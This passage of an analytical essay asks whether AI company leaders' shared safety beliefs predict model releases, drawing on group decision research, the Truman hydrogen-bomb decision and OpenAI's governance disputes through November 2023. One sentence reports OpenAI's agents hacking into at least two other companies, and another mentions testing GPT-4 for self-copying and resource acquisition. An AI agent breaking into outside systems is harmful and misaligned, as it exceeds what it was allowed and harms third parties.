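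Anyone who used the Israeli cabinet's unanimity to predict what it would do next would have been wrong within five days. The British case is less clear. Hitler's demands had changed the situation by September, so the ministers' argument that month doesn't show that they had been hiding doubts in August.

People can also stay silent because they agree. *Framing the National Interest* (Maoz, 1990) quotes Louis Johnson, the American defence secretary in 1950, on the meeting where President Truman's advisers discussed sending forces to fight in Korea. Johnson recalled that anyone who wanted to oppose direct intervention should have done so then, and that nobody did. He also said he thought the decision was right.

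Requiring everyone to agree can bring out disagreements that would otherwise stay hidden. Research suggests that juries requiring unanimity spend more time on the evidence, while those that need only a majority concentrate on collecting votes. In an experiment with mathematical problems, some groups found a right answer that none of their members had found alone, and most of these groups had to be unanimous.

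But a group that worked hard to reach unanimity is reluctant to reopen the question. Under majority rule, members who lost the vote have a reason to watch for signs that the decision was a mistake. At an AI company, an executive who voted against a release and stayed at the company might be the first to take reports of misuse seriously.

### Changing the choice without changing minds

Social psychologists had long known that a group's choice can differ from what its members' initial views would suggest. Most assumed that members change their minds during the discussion. Maoz argues that members may keep their original preferences but choose something else because someone has managed the process to produce that choice.

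One way to do this is to control the order of votes. Suppose three leaders of an AI company rank their options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Release now | Limited release | Delay |
| Ben | Limited release | Delay | Release now |
| Carla | Delay | Release now | Limited release |

Carla dislikes a limited release most because it would give a few large customers the model while outside researchers could not study it.

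In a vote between two options, releasing now beats a limited release by two to one, a limited release beats a delay, and a delay beats releasing now. If the chair holds one vote between two options and a second between the winner and the third option, the third option always wins. A chair who wants to release now can therefore hold the first vote between a limited release and a delay. The limited release wins, then loses to releasing now. If the first vote were between releasing now and a limited release, the same preferences would produce a delay.

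Members could prevent this by thinking ahead and voting against their real preference in the first round. But in the experiments Maoz cites, only about 30% of choices were strategic in this way.

A leader can also divide a plan into steps. In December 1981, most Israeli ministers flatly rejected a plan for a large invasion of Lebanon. Over the next five months, Prime Minister Menachem Begin and Defence Minister Ariel Sharon tried and failed at least five times to win support for some kind of invasion. In May a majority supported a limited plan, but seven of the 18 ministers voted against it, and the government shelved it again.

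The invasion began in June. Sharon then authorised advances that the cabinet had not approved and would almost certainly have rejected. With the army already in its new positions, ministers approved further measures against their own judgement.

The leaders of an AI company might likewise refuse to release a risky model to everyone but agree to a trial with ten customers. The trial might then grow to a hundred, and by the time the leaders discuss a general release, withdrawing the model would mean breaking contracts. They may end up abandoning their safety promise without ever deciding to.

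Manipulation of this kind is easier when one person controls the information. Maoz gives the example of Kissinger, who as national security adviser passed on almost all the information about policy problems that reached President Nixon. In a less centralised system, people can offer competing accounts of what is happening, which is a good reason for open dispute before a decision.

### Whether discussion corrects mistakes

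Open dispute helps only if somebody in the group sees what the others have missed. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, ran three large online experiments to find out whether groups correct three common biases that make people more aggressive in foreign policy:

- taking bigger risks when facing a loss
- assuming that someone who caused harm meant to do it
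- thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it

On average, groups were as biased as individuals. Neither groups with a hierarchy nor those without one reduced the biases significantly. Diverse groups did about as badly as groups with similar members and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn't just one man making call?* (2022), Kertzer added that groups may sometimes take even more risk than individuals when they face a loss.

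A group isn't necessarily more likely to be right than one person. Suppose five people each have a 60% chance of judging a question correctly, independently of one another. Their majority will be right about 68% of the time. But if a bias lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 32% of the time, which is worse than any one member alone.

This is a problem for the idea that open discussion protects beliefs. If a company has fallen behind a competitor, all its leaders may see the situation as a loss and be willing to gamble on an early release. They could then argue about the details without anyone questioning the gamble. The participants in these experiments were not executives, though, and the tasks did not involve keeping an earlier promise. A colleague who can point to a written commitment may have more influence than one who can only offer another opinion.

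### Procedure in 39 foreign policy cases

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) tested whether better procedures lead to better decisions in *Decision Making during International Crises*. They looked for seven symptoms of defective decision-making in how American presidents handled 19 crises after the Second World War, and outside experts rated each crisis's outcome. Crises handled with more of these symptoms tended to end worse for American interests and were more likely to increase international conflict.

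Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, identified five conditions that lead to faulty procedures: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedures, an inflated opinion of the group, closed-mindedness and pressure to conform. Having similar members did not correlate with faulty decisions, contrary to what Janis had expected. This suggests that like-minded leaders can decide well if the person in charge doesn't push for a favourite option and the group works through the alternatives methodically.

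Their later book, *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, covers 39 cases from nine administrations. According to Fulton's review, *Group Thinking* (2010), Schafer and Crichlow examined 37 variables:

- 11 about the external situation, such as the level of threat
- 11 about the structure of the group
- 8 about its procedures, such as how well it searched for information
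- 7 about the leader's psychology

They compared these with two outcomes, whether the decision advanced the national interest and whether it reduced international conflict. Only one situational variable was statistically significant. Group structure and procedures were significantly related to the outcomes, though some individual variables were not. Schafer and Crichlow had reported a similar pattern in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002).

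They disagree with Janis's advice to make groups less cohesive, and recommend balancing cohesion with contrary opinion. Their account of the 2003 decision to invade Iraq shows why dispute alone is not enough. They describe the group around President George W. Bush as "unsystematic, warring, biased, and cloistered away". Its members fought with one another but still cut themselves off from outside views.

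The study tested 37 variables, so about two would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if none had any effect. Its 39 cases are also too few to separate the effects of so many variables. Fulton also complains that Schafer and Crichlow were reluctant to abandon their model when the results did not support it. Like the research on strategic consensus, the study measured how well decisions turned out, not whether they matched stated beliefs.

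### Organised dissent

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), Alexander George proposed that a president deliberately bring together people who favour different policies and hear them argue before committing to one.

George thought this would work only under certain conditions. The advocates need roughly equal information, staff and access, because a lone critic with no analysts will lose to a department with hundreds. The president has to take part himself, and there must be enough time for a real debate. Someone with no policy to promote should manage the process, strengthen the weaker side and find an advocate for any serious option that has none.

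At an AI company, this would mean giving the person who argues for delay the same test results, computing power and time with the chief executive as the person who argues for release. Even then, the leaders could hear the case for delay and release the model anyway. George Ball, the under secretary of state, repeatedly argued to President Johnson and his advisers against escalating the Vietnam War, but Johnson escalated it.

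### When there are too many views

Mintz and Wayne (2016), in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, argue that division can be as damaging as conformity. They call it polythink when a group's members see a problem so differently that they cannot form a coherent policy. Members leak information to undermine policies they oppose, withhold it from one another and make their own preferences look better than they are. Mintz and Wayne think most good decisions come from groups between the extremes of conformity and division.

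Some divided groups settle for an option because it partly satisfies everyone. As a candidate, Barack Obama promised to withdraw from Iraq in 16 months, while some military commanders wanted 23. His administration chose 19. Mintz and Wayne say it did so mainly to balance the two views, not necessarily because 19 months was the best strategy.

Other divided groups cannot decide at all. Obama had also promised to engage with Iran, but in 2009 his administration could not agree on when to talk, with whom or about what, so it continued the existing policy of containment. Division kept a stated belief from becoming policy, as supporters of consensus would expect.

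Polythink has some of the same weaknesses as groupthink. Mintz and Wayne say that both conditions lead groups to consider too few options and avoid reopening old decisions, and most of their examples are failures. An investigator who finds only those two symptoms can't tell which condition caused them. Mintz and Wayne suggest comparing the options and criteria each member had in mind. This would distinguish the two conditions better, but it requires records that AI companies rarely publish.

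### What this predicts for an AI company

If this view is right, a company is most likely to act on its stated beliefs when someone can argue against a release beforehand, in front of the people who decide, without losing their job. An objection that reaches the leaders after the launch announcement is usually too late, and one raised only within the safety team may never reach them. The best evidence would be a document from before the release that records the objection and the leaders' response.

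Leaders also need a way to settle the dispute. If the company promised to complete outside testing and its leaders compromise on half the tests, they have broken the promise. If they deadlock, the result depends on the company's rules. The model stays unreleased if everyone must approve it, and the company may look cautious even though its leaders never agreed to be. If releases go ahead by default, the model comes out despite the deadlock. A dispute can also turn into a struggle over who runs the company, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023.

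The prediction could fail in two ways. Leaders might hear a well-prepared objection, discuss it at length and still release a model that their own rules required them to hold back. Or leaders with no visible dissent among them might keep a safety promise even if doing so badly hurt the company.

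## The view that competition and control of the decision outweigh agreement

Suppose the five leaders of an AI company all sincerely put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. They want only to make a catastrophe less likely, and they must decide whether to release a model that would keep them level with their main rival.

Leaders who agree that the risk is 20% can still make different release decisions, depending on how they expect holding a model back to change that risk. If a leader thinks that holding the model back would lower the risk to 19%, because the rival would feel less pressure to hurry, they should hold it back. If they think that the rival would take the lead and be less careful, raising the risk to 21%, they should release it.

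The overall risk depends on which company leads the field and how dangerous each would be in the lead. Suppose that if a careful company releases its model, it and its rival are equally likely to lead, and that the risk is 16% if the careful company leads and 24% if the rival does. The overall risk is then 20%. Holding the model back could make both companies slower and safer, reduce the careful company's chance of leading, or do both.

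| Effect of holding the model back | Careful company's chance of leading | Risk if it leads | Risk if the rival leads | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 50% | 16% | 24% | 20% |
| Both companies slow down | 50% | 15% | 23% | 19% |
| The rival gains ground | 37.5% | 16% | 24% | 21% |
| Both slow down and the rival gains ground | 37.5% | 15% | 23% | 20% |

In the last row the two effects cancel out, so a small disagreement about how much ground the company would lose is enough to reverse the decision. Agreeing on a higher risk, such as 60%, would not help, because leaders would still need to know whether their restraint raises or lowers it.

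The rival's leaders may reason the same way about the first company. If so, each company releases its model to keep the other from leading, although at most one can be right about which is more dangerous.

### Responsible employees in an irresponsible company

Financial incentives can also favour release. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1% chance of ending the world, while waiting carries a 2% chance of bankrupting the company. Shareholders who cared only about money would prefer to release, because their shares would be worthless either way and bankruptcy is more likely.

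A company can take the reckless option even if most of its people are decent and nobody is plotting anything. This can happen even though employees have a reason to refuse, since they would presumably rather lose their jobs than die.

One reason is selective hiring. People who think the work could kill everyone are less likely to apply, and some who do join will leave because they find it too stressful or feel sidelined. Even if managers don't screen for beliefs, hiring people who seem excited about the product will bring in fewer who fear it. The remaining staff may sincerely agree about the risk, but partly because people who would have disagreed never joined or have left.

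Those who stay have reasons to think well of their work. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, imagines a researcher who thinks that OpenAI or Google will destroy the world with or without his help. Turning down a job there would cost him a very large salary and change almost nothing. But *Making Sense of the Death Race* argues that this sort of calculation explains less than ordinary self-deception does. Founders tend to be optimists, engineers become attached to their own solutions, and AI researchers get used to the odds. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years, while AI researchers casually discuss chances of doom above 10%.

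Employees also face a collective action problem. An engineer who resigns over a release delays it slightly, and the company hires a replacement who is perhaps a little less skilled. Two hundred resigning together might stop it, but none of them knows whether the others would follow. If the company shares worrying test results with only one team, most of the staff won't know they have a reason to resign.

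It is unclear how much this matters at the main AI companies. The argument about hiring is also hard to refute, because someone who finds no bias in a company's hiring rules can always suspect a subtler bias. Employees who stay may be making a reasonable bet, because a successful company can pay for safety research, show competitors that some precautions are cheap, and lobby for regulation. That bet looks worse when people at several competing companies are making it, each expecting their own employer to use its power better than the others.

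### A slowdown that no company will start alone

Companies face the same problem with one another. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories, who included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

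This agreement is unusually broad, covering both the risk and what should happen next. But wanting everyone to slow down together doesn't commit any company to holding back a particular model, and most of the signatories have no power to block a release.

Whether the situation is a classic prisoner's dilemma, as Axios calls it, depends on what the leaders want. Suppose the leader of the careful company thinks the risk is 15% if both companies slow down, 20% if both race, 21% if only his slows down, and 18% if only the rival does. If he cares only about the risk, he will race if the rival races and slow down if the rival slows down. An agreement with reliable inspections could then give him the assurance he needs to slow down. If he cares more about winning than about avoiding three percentage points of risk, he will want to race even if the rival slows down. In that case it is a prisoner's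 dilemma, and he might sign the agreement and cheat.

A pause by one country may not last long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A company that paused alone would also have to worry about its American competitors.

Still, competition doesn't prevent every pause. Altman said OpenAI had paused model training after its agents hacked into at least two other companies that summer. But in the short run, a company loses less by pausing training than by withholding a finished model.

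### Whether someone else really would do it

The 21% in the first example depends on a belief about rivals that may be false or merely convenient. Musk warned about AI for years before he founded xAI. In June 2025 he said he had realised that it was "happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He also said that even if the result wasn't good for humanity, he would at least like to be alive to see it. The remark that AI is happening anyway is a claim about what others would do, but his wish to see the result would be compatible with building AI even if his own restraint would have helped.

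If Anyone Builds It also questions whether AI researchers are sincere when they say that China will build superintelligence if they do not. It argues that they gave no such reason when OpenAI began, and that if they believed it, one would expect them at least to raise the idea of a treaty. The point about timing is fair for China, but the general argument that someone else will build AI anyway predates OpenAI. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that AI was probably going to happen anyway and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The point about treaties is weaker now that Altman and Anthropic have both called for coordination, though there is little risk in calling for an agreement you don't expect to get.

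An investigator can test the belief by checking whether, after a company held a model back, a rival soon released something similar with weaker safeguards. The investigator can also check whether the leaders tried to estimate the effect of their own restraint before they dismissed it. The most revealing evidence would be what a company does when it no longer faces pressure from rivals. If it releases models only because of its rivals, it should slow down when it is far ahead of them or when they stop, a condition that Anthropic partly wrote into its changed pause commitment in 2026. If the company finds a new reason to continue each time, competition probably wasn't its motive.

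The belief that other companies will release early can also be self-fulfilling. If every company acts on it, each will see the others release early and conclude that it was right.

### Who can commit the company

Agreement may also fail to affect a release because the people who agree aren't the ones who decide. Hermann and Hermann (1989) proposed in *Who Makes Foreign Policy Decisions and How* that a government's decision unit, the people with the final say, takes one of three forms. The decision unit at an AI company could take the same forms.

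| Decision unit | At an AI company | What an investigator needs to know next |
|---|---|---|
| Predominant leader | A founder who holds most of the votes | How much he responds to information and other people's views |
| Single group | An executive committee that decides together | Whether members are loyal mainly to the group or to bodies outside it |
| Coalition | A chief executive, a board and a major investor, none of whom can act alone | Whether they have agreed rules for deciding |

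An official hierarchy can mislead outsiders about who controls a decision. Beasley, Kaarbo and colleagues (2001), in *People and Processes in Foreign Policymaking*, give the example of Iran in 1979, when students took hostages at the American embassy. Ayatollah Khomeini, the militant clerics, the moderates and the students were still struggling for power, and all of them had to be involved in any decision. American officials mistakenly thought that Khomeini was in sole charge.

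Attending a meeting doesn't by itself make someone part of the decision unit. In 1999, the Turkish minister responsible for Cyprus joined discussions about whether to accept the terms offered for European Union candidacy. He disagreed with the decision but could not block or reverse it, so Beasley and colleagues count him as an adviser. A safety officer who attends every release meeting may be in the same position.

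### The test on 65 decisions

Beasley and colleagues tested this framework on 65 cases from 31 countries. For each one, an analyst identified the decision unit and answered the framework's questions about it. The answers pointed to one of six outcomes:

- everyone concurs
- one party's position prevails
- the parties reach a mutual compromise or consensus
- they reach a compromise that favours one side
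- they deadlock
- they cannot agree and take separate, mostly symbolic actions

The analyst then compared this outcome with the historical record, and Beasley and colleagues judged from the comparison whether the two matched. The outcome and the record matched in 54 cases, or 83%. The rate was similar for predominant leaders (22 of 26), single groups (20 of 24) and coalitions (12 of 15).

These outcomes cover whose views counted and how the deliberations ended, but not what the government did. An analyst could correctly predict that the defence minister would prevail without knowing whether he wanted war. The analysts also worked from historical accounts that included how each case ended, so they may have leaned towards answers that gave the right result. Graduate students prepared 77% of the cases, generally from secondary sources, and Beasley and colleagues do not claim that the sample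 is representative. The 83% figure is hard to judge without the accuracy of a simpler rule for comparison, such as predicting that the most senior person gets his way.

The students also rated their confidence in each answer. When all their ratings for a case were high, the predicted outcome matched history 95% of the time, compared with 47% when none were. The framework may work better with good information, or the students may have felt more confident when their answers pointed to the actual outcome.

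The framework added little when everyone agreed from the start on what to do. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, for example, the British cabinet agreed on a response and acted on it. This limits how far control can outweigh agreement, because if all the leaders want to hold a model back, it hardly matters which of them decides. But 71% of the cases involved disagreement. The cabinet also agreed on an action, and leaders who agree about a risk may still disagree about what to do.

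Beasley and colleagues asked 12 graduate students whether each outcome owed more to the people who made the decision or to the political constraints they faced. The students chose the people in 51% of cases and the constraints in 46%. These results give little support for ranking either control or competition above the other.

The balance may depend on the type of decision unit. Outside pressure has more effect on a group that must be unanimous and whose members answer to other bodies than on a leader who pays little attention to other people's views. In an earlier study of 25 countries, Hermann and Hermann found that decision units open to outside pressure behaved more cautiously, while closed ones took more extreme action. AI companies could show the opposite pattern, because much of the outside pressure on them favours release, and a founder who can ignore investors is free to hold a model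 back.

### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

When the United States decided to develop the hydrogen bomb, it faced a dangerous rival, and one person had the final say. In September 1949, President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Some scientists and members of Congress wanted to respond by building "the Super", which would use an atomic bomb to ignite hydrogen fuel and release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb alone.

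The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Eight of the committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October 1949. Their chairman, Oppenheimer (1949), reported in *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb* that none of them endorsed the proposal, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

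The committee was less united on what the United States should promise. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop the bomb and wrote that it "should never be produced". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted to invite other countries to join the pledge. In response to the fear that the Soviet Union would build the bomb, the six argued that American work on it would not deter the Soviets and that, if they ever used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its existing atomic bombs.

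In November, the commission's chairman, Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, sent Truman the views of its five commissioners. They agreed on 11 technical premises and seven general considerations, including these:

- The bomb had a better than even chance of working.
- Perhaps ten of them could pollute the atmosphere to a dangerous extent.
- The Soviet Union could probably build one about as quickly as the United States.
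- Programmes in both countries would intensify the arms race.

They still split three to two. David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against developing the bomb at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international controls and, if that failed, to develop the bomb if the military agreed.

Their disagreement resembled the choice between 19% and 21%. Dean thought that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and have no good effect on the Kremlin. Smyth thought that renouncing it would show good faith, which could help new negotiations, and would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Five people who accepted the same facts about the danger reached opposite recommendations, partly because they disagreed about what the Soviet Union would do.

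The commissioners acknowledged that the decision belonged to the president, and Truman said it was his and nobody else's, according to Time. He was also hearing from the military, which thought it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, according to records published by the State Department.

Truman asked three men to advise him. Lilienthal was opposed, Defence Secretary Louis Johnson was in favour, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson was undecided. According to an account from Oxford University Press, Johnson sent the military's recommendation to Truman, bypassing the other two. Truman had already made up his mind when all three met him on 31 January 1950, and the meeting lasted seven minutes.

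The same day, Truman's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) announced that work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In a more cautious letter to Lilienthal, he told the commission to assess whether the bomb was technically feasible and to settle the scale and pace of the work with the Defence Department, according to the archive entry *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). But the letter also called for concurrent work on the necessary ordnance and a means of carrying the bomb, as Foster, the acting secretary of defence, notes in a later memorandum, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*. So Truman left the size of the programme open, but he rejected the renunciation that six of the eight scientists and three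 of the five commissioners had recommended.

The scientists' agreement did not bind Truman because they were advisers who couldn't commit the government or stop him from doing so. The case therefore doesn't test what happens when leaders themselves agree. It also can't separate the effect of control from that of competition. Truman reportedly asked whether the Soviet Union could build the bomb, and when his advisers said it could, he saw no choice. Another president might have felt the same way.

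Oppenheimer's later change of mind fits competition better than control, since he did not control the decision. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* says that he reversed his position after Edward Teller's work in 1951 showed that the bomb was possible, largely because he thought the Soviets would inevitably make one. At his 1954 security clearance hearing, a lawyer reminded him that he had signed a statement that the bomb "should never be produced". In testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he conceded that the statement opposed the whole programme, not only a crash effort. But he also said that the scientists had told the commission their opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. An investigator who took "never" literally would have overestimated how firm the stated belief was.

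American restraint might not have stopped the Soviet bomb. A *Research note* in *International Security* points out that Soviet writers do not cite Truman's decision as a stimulus for their own programme, which appears to have responded to internal pressures, though they may have had political reasons for not describing it as a reaction to the Americans. Yet Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. He thought that America's large stock of atomic bombs would have protected it even if the Soviet Union had built a hydrogen bomb first. A leader may therefore be right that a rival will go ahead anyway, but to justify doing the same, he also has to show that letting the rival get there first would do serious harm.

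### What competition and control predict for AI companies

If competition determines release decisions, companies with united and divided leaderships should behave alike when they face the same pressure from rivals. They should speed up their releases after a competitor's launch and drop slow or expensive safeguards when their lead shrinks. When they show restraint, it should be because they are far ahead or their competitors have stopped too. A company that held back a finished model on safety grounds while losing customers to a rival would be strong evidence against this view.

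If control of the decision matters more than agreement, the stated beliefs of the people who hold that control should predict a release better than the average view of the other leaders. Releases should also change when control changes hands, even if competition and opinion in the rest of the company stay the same. The effect of control should be easiest to see where a founder holds unusual power, as at Meta and xAI. Evidence that colleagues with no power to block a release had persuaded such a founder to abandon one he wanted would count against this view.

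Even a founder with full control may be hard to predict. The framework of Beasley and colleagues was the best fit for leaders such as Saddam Hussein, who pursued their aims with little regard for circumstances. It was the worst fit for leaders such as Anwar Sadat of Egypt, who had firm goals but waited for a politically safe way to reach them.

The two explanations predict opposite decisions when a founder with firm control believes his new model is too dangerous to release but his rivals are already releasing similar ones. He will release it if competition matters more and hold it back if control matters more.

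## OpenAI from 2019 to 2025, when its leaders disagreed about risk

When OpenAI started in 2015, its founders thought that advanced AI could be dangerous and that no single person should control it. They soon fell out over control of a planned for-profit arm. According to Altman's testimony in Gold and Delouya (2026), *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, Musk wanted "total control" at the start and promised to reduce it later. Altman didn't believe Musk would ever give it up. Musk left the board in 2018.

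Much of the evidence about OpenAI's later disputes comes from Musk's 2024 lawsuit, which went to trial in 2026. The witnesses testified under oath, but several had reasons to favour one side. Musk owns a competitor, and two of the former executives who testified had founded their own AI companies. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

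### Releasing GPT-2 in steps

OpenAI said in its April 2018 charter that it expected to publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write a coherent page of text, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale.

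The charter had only stated an expectation, so releasing the full model wouldn't have broken it. The verdict on the February decision is therefore "cannot be told".

In May 2019, OpenAI announced a plan that ruled out releasing the full GPT-2 model immediately. It would release larger versions one at a time and leave time after each to look for misuse, while selected partners studied the full model. Its releases matched this plan. The February version had 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and OpenAI released versions with 345 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. By then other groups had released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule "to provide the community with a test case".

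OpenAI called this its original plan, but MIT Technology Review points out that it changed the February decision to withhold the full model. The change didn't break a promise, because in February OpenAI had called that decision an experiment and said it would discuss it again in six months.

The plan also cost OpenAI little, since GPT-2 was a research project with no paying customers. Rivals already affected the decision, as one reason OpenAI gave for releasing the May version was that many others could train a similar model.

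The February announcement lists Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and Ilya Sutskever among its authors. The first three later left to found Anthropic, and Sutskever later voted to dismiss Altman. But there is no good public evidence that the leaders disagreed about GPT-2 at the time, so OpenAI's clearest early example of a release that matched its stated safety beliefs is not a test of how leaders act when they disagree.

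### The departures of 2020

Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's research, left in December 2020. Anthropic's seven founders were all former OpenAI leaders, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

Amodei has since denied that he left because of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. He has said that he and his colleagues had their own view of how to build powerful AI carefully, and that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision.

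Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, described a struggle over control in a 2023 memo to the board. He wrote that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have its president, Greg Brockman, fired. He criticised Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. When lawyers questioned him in October 2025, Sutskever said he didn't know the conditions precisely but thought they were unfair. He was hardly neutral, because the memo listed him and Brockman as Amodei's opponents in the dispute.

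Both accounts may be true, since a research head could want more control because he thinks his colleagues are careless, because he is ambitious, or both. Neither account mentions a specific release that Amodei tried to stop. That June, OpenAI had released GPT-3 through an online service instead of publishing its weights, so that it could cut off people who misused the model.

### ChatGPT and the case for iterative deployment

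OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Shivon Zilis, then on the board, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. But Helen Toner, another director, had said on a podcast in 2024 that the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection.

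OpenAI had described ChatGPT as a research preview, based it on a family of models that developers could already use, and did not expect it to become so popular. This helps explain why nobody consulted the board. But a board that is supposed to put safety before profit can't do so if it learns about products only after their release.

No known rule required OpenAI to tell the board before it released a product, so the verdict is "cannot be told".

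Altman has defended the release of ChatGPT on safety grounds. In *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, a 2023 magazine profile, he said he had "zero regrets" about it and considered it a public service. He argued that OpenAI could have kept building in private, but the public would then have had no chance to prepare for what it eventually released.

In February 2023, OpenAI published a statement on its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In it, OpenAI argued for iterative deployment, which means releasing AI in steps and learning from how people use it. OpenAI's reasons were that users find problems that laboratory tests miss, that governments and the public need experience with AI before they can respond sensibly to it, and that several small steps are safer than one large one.

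The argument works best when mistakes are reversible. A company can change a chatbot that gives bad advice, but if the chatbot helps someone start an epidemic, learning from the mistake would come too late to prevent the harm. Releases can also make rivals hurry, as ChatGPT did at Google, so each release may leave less time to learn before the next.

Iterative deployment is also compatible with very different decisions. OpenAI gave the public weaker versions of GPT-2 for months while partners studied the strongest one, but it released ChatGPT to everyone at once. A belief in iterative deployment could have justified releasing ChatGPT earlier, later or in a small trial, so it can't explain why OpenAI released it when it did. In its 2023 statement, OpenAI acknowledged that the downsides of continuous deployment might one day outweigh the benefits, but it named no test result that would show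 this had happened.

### GPT-4 and the joint safety board

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI trained the model to refuse more harmful requests.

OpenAI also asked forecasters how the release might speed up competition between AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this effect. OpenAI published the forecast with the model and did not wait the extra six months. The leaders' concern about a race had influenced what they investigated but had no visible effect on the release date.

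Three weeks before it released GPT-4, OpenAI said that companies like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. An outside group, the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of GPT-4 for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources. The group didn't test the final version, and OpenAI hadn't said what would count as an audit. The verdict is "cannot be told", although the long testing period shows more care than this verdict suggests.

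There had already been a problem with a smaller release of GPT-4. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to approve new models. In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that it had run small tests before the board reviewed them. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI's directors learned of the trial when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

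The trial broke the approval rule, so it counts as a mismatch with OpenAI's stated safety beliefs. But Microsoft ran the trial, and it isn't clear that OpenAI's leaders chose to skip the review. The case is better evidence of weak control than of leaders who disagreed and then ignored their own beliefs.

The *Journal* also reported that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one.

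A similar dispute arose over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". At the trial, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra.

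Sutskever had raised the same matter in his memo, but he testified that he had relied on what Murati told him. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the board, or whether Altman wanted it to. Because the verdict depends on this fact, the verdict has to be "cannot be told".

### Five days in November 2023

In June 2023, five months before OpenAI's board fired him, Altman told an interviewer that no one person should be trusted with the company and that it was important that the board could fire him.

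Three members had left the board that year. The remaining six were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had thought it impossible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman.

In October, Toner co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board.

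By then Sutskever was also discussing Altman with Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, who asked him for evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo to the three directors as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He did not check the claims with most of the people he named.

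On Friday 17 November, these four directors removed Altman as chief executive and Brockman as chairman. The other two directors, Altman and Brockman, had no part in the decision. The announcement said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Fortune (2023) reported that Murati would serve as interim chief executive. Brockman resigned the same day.

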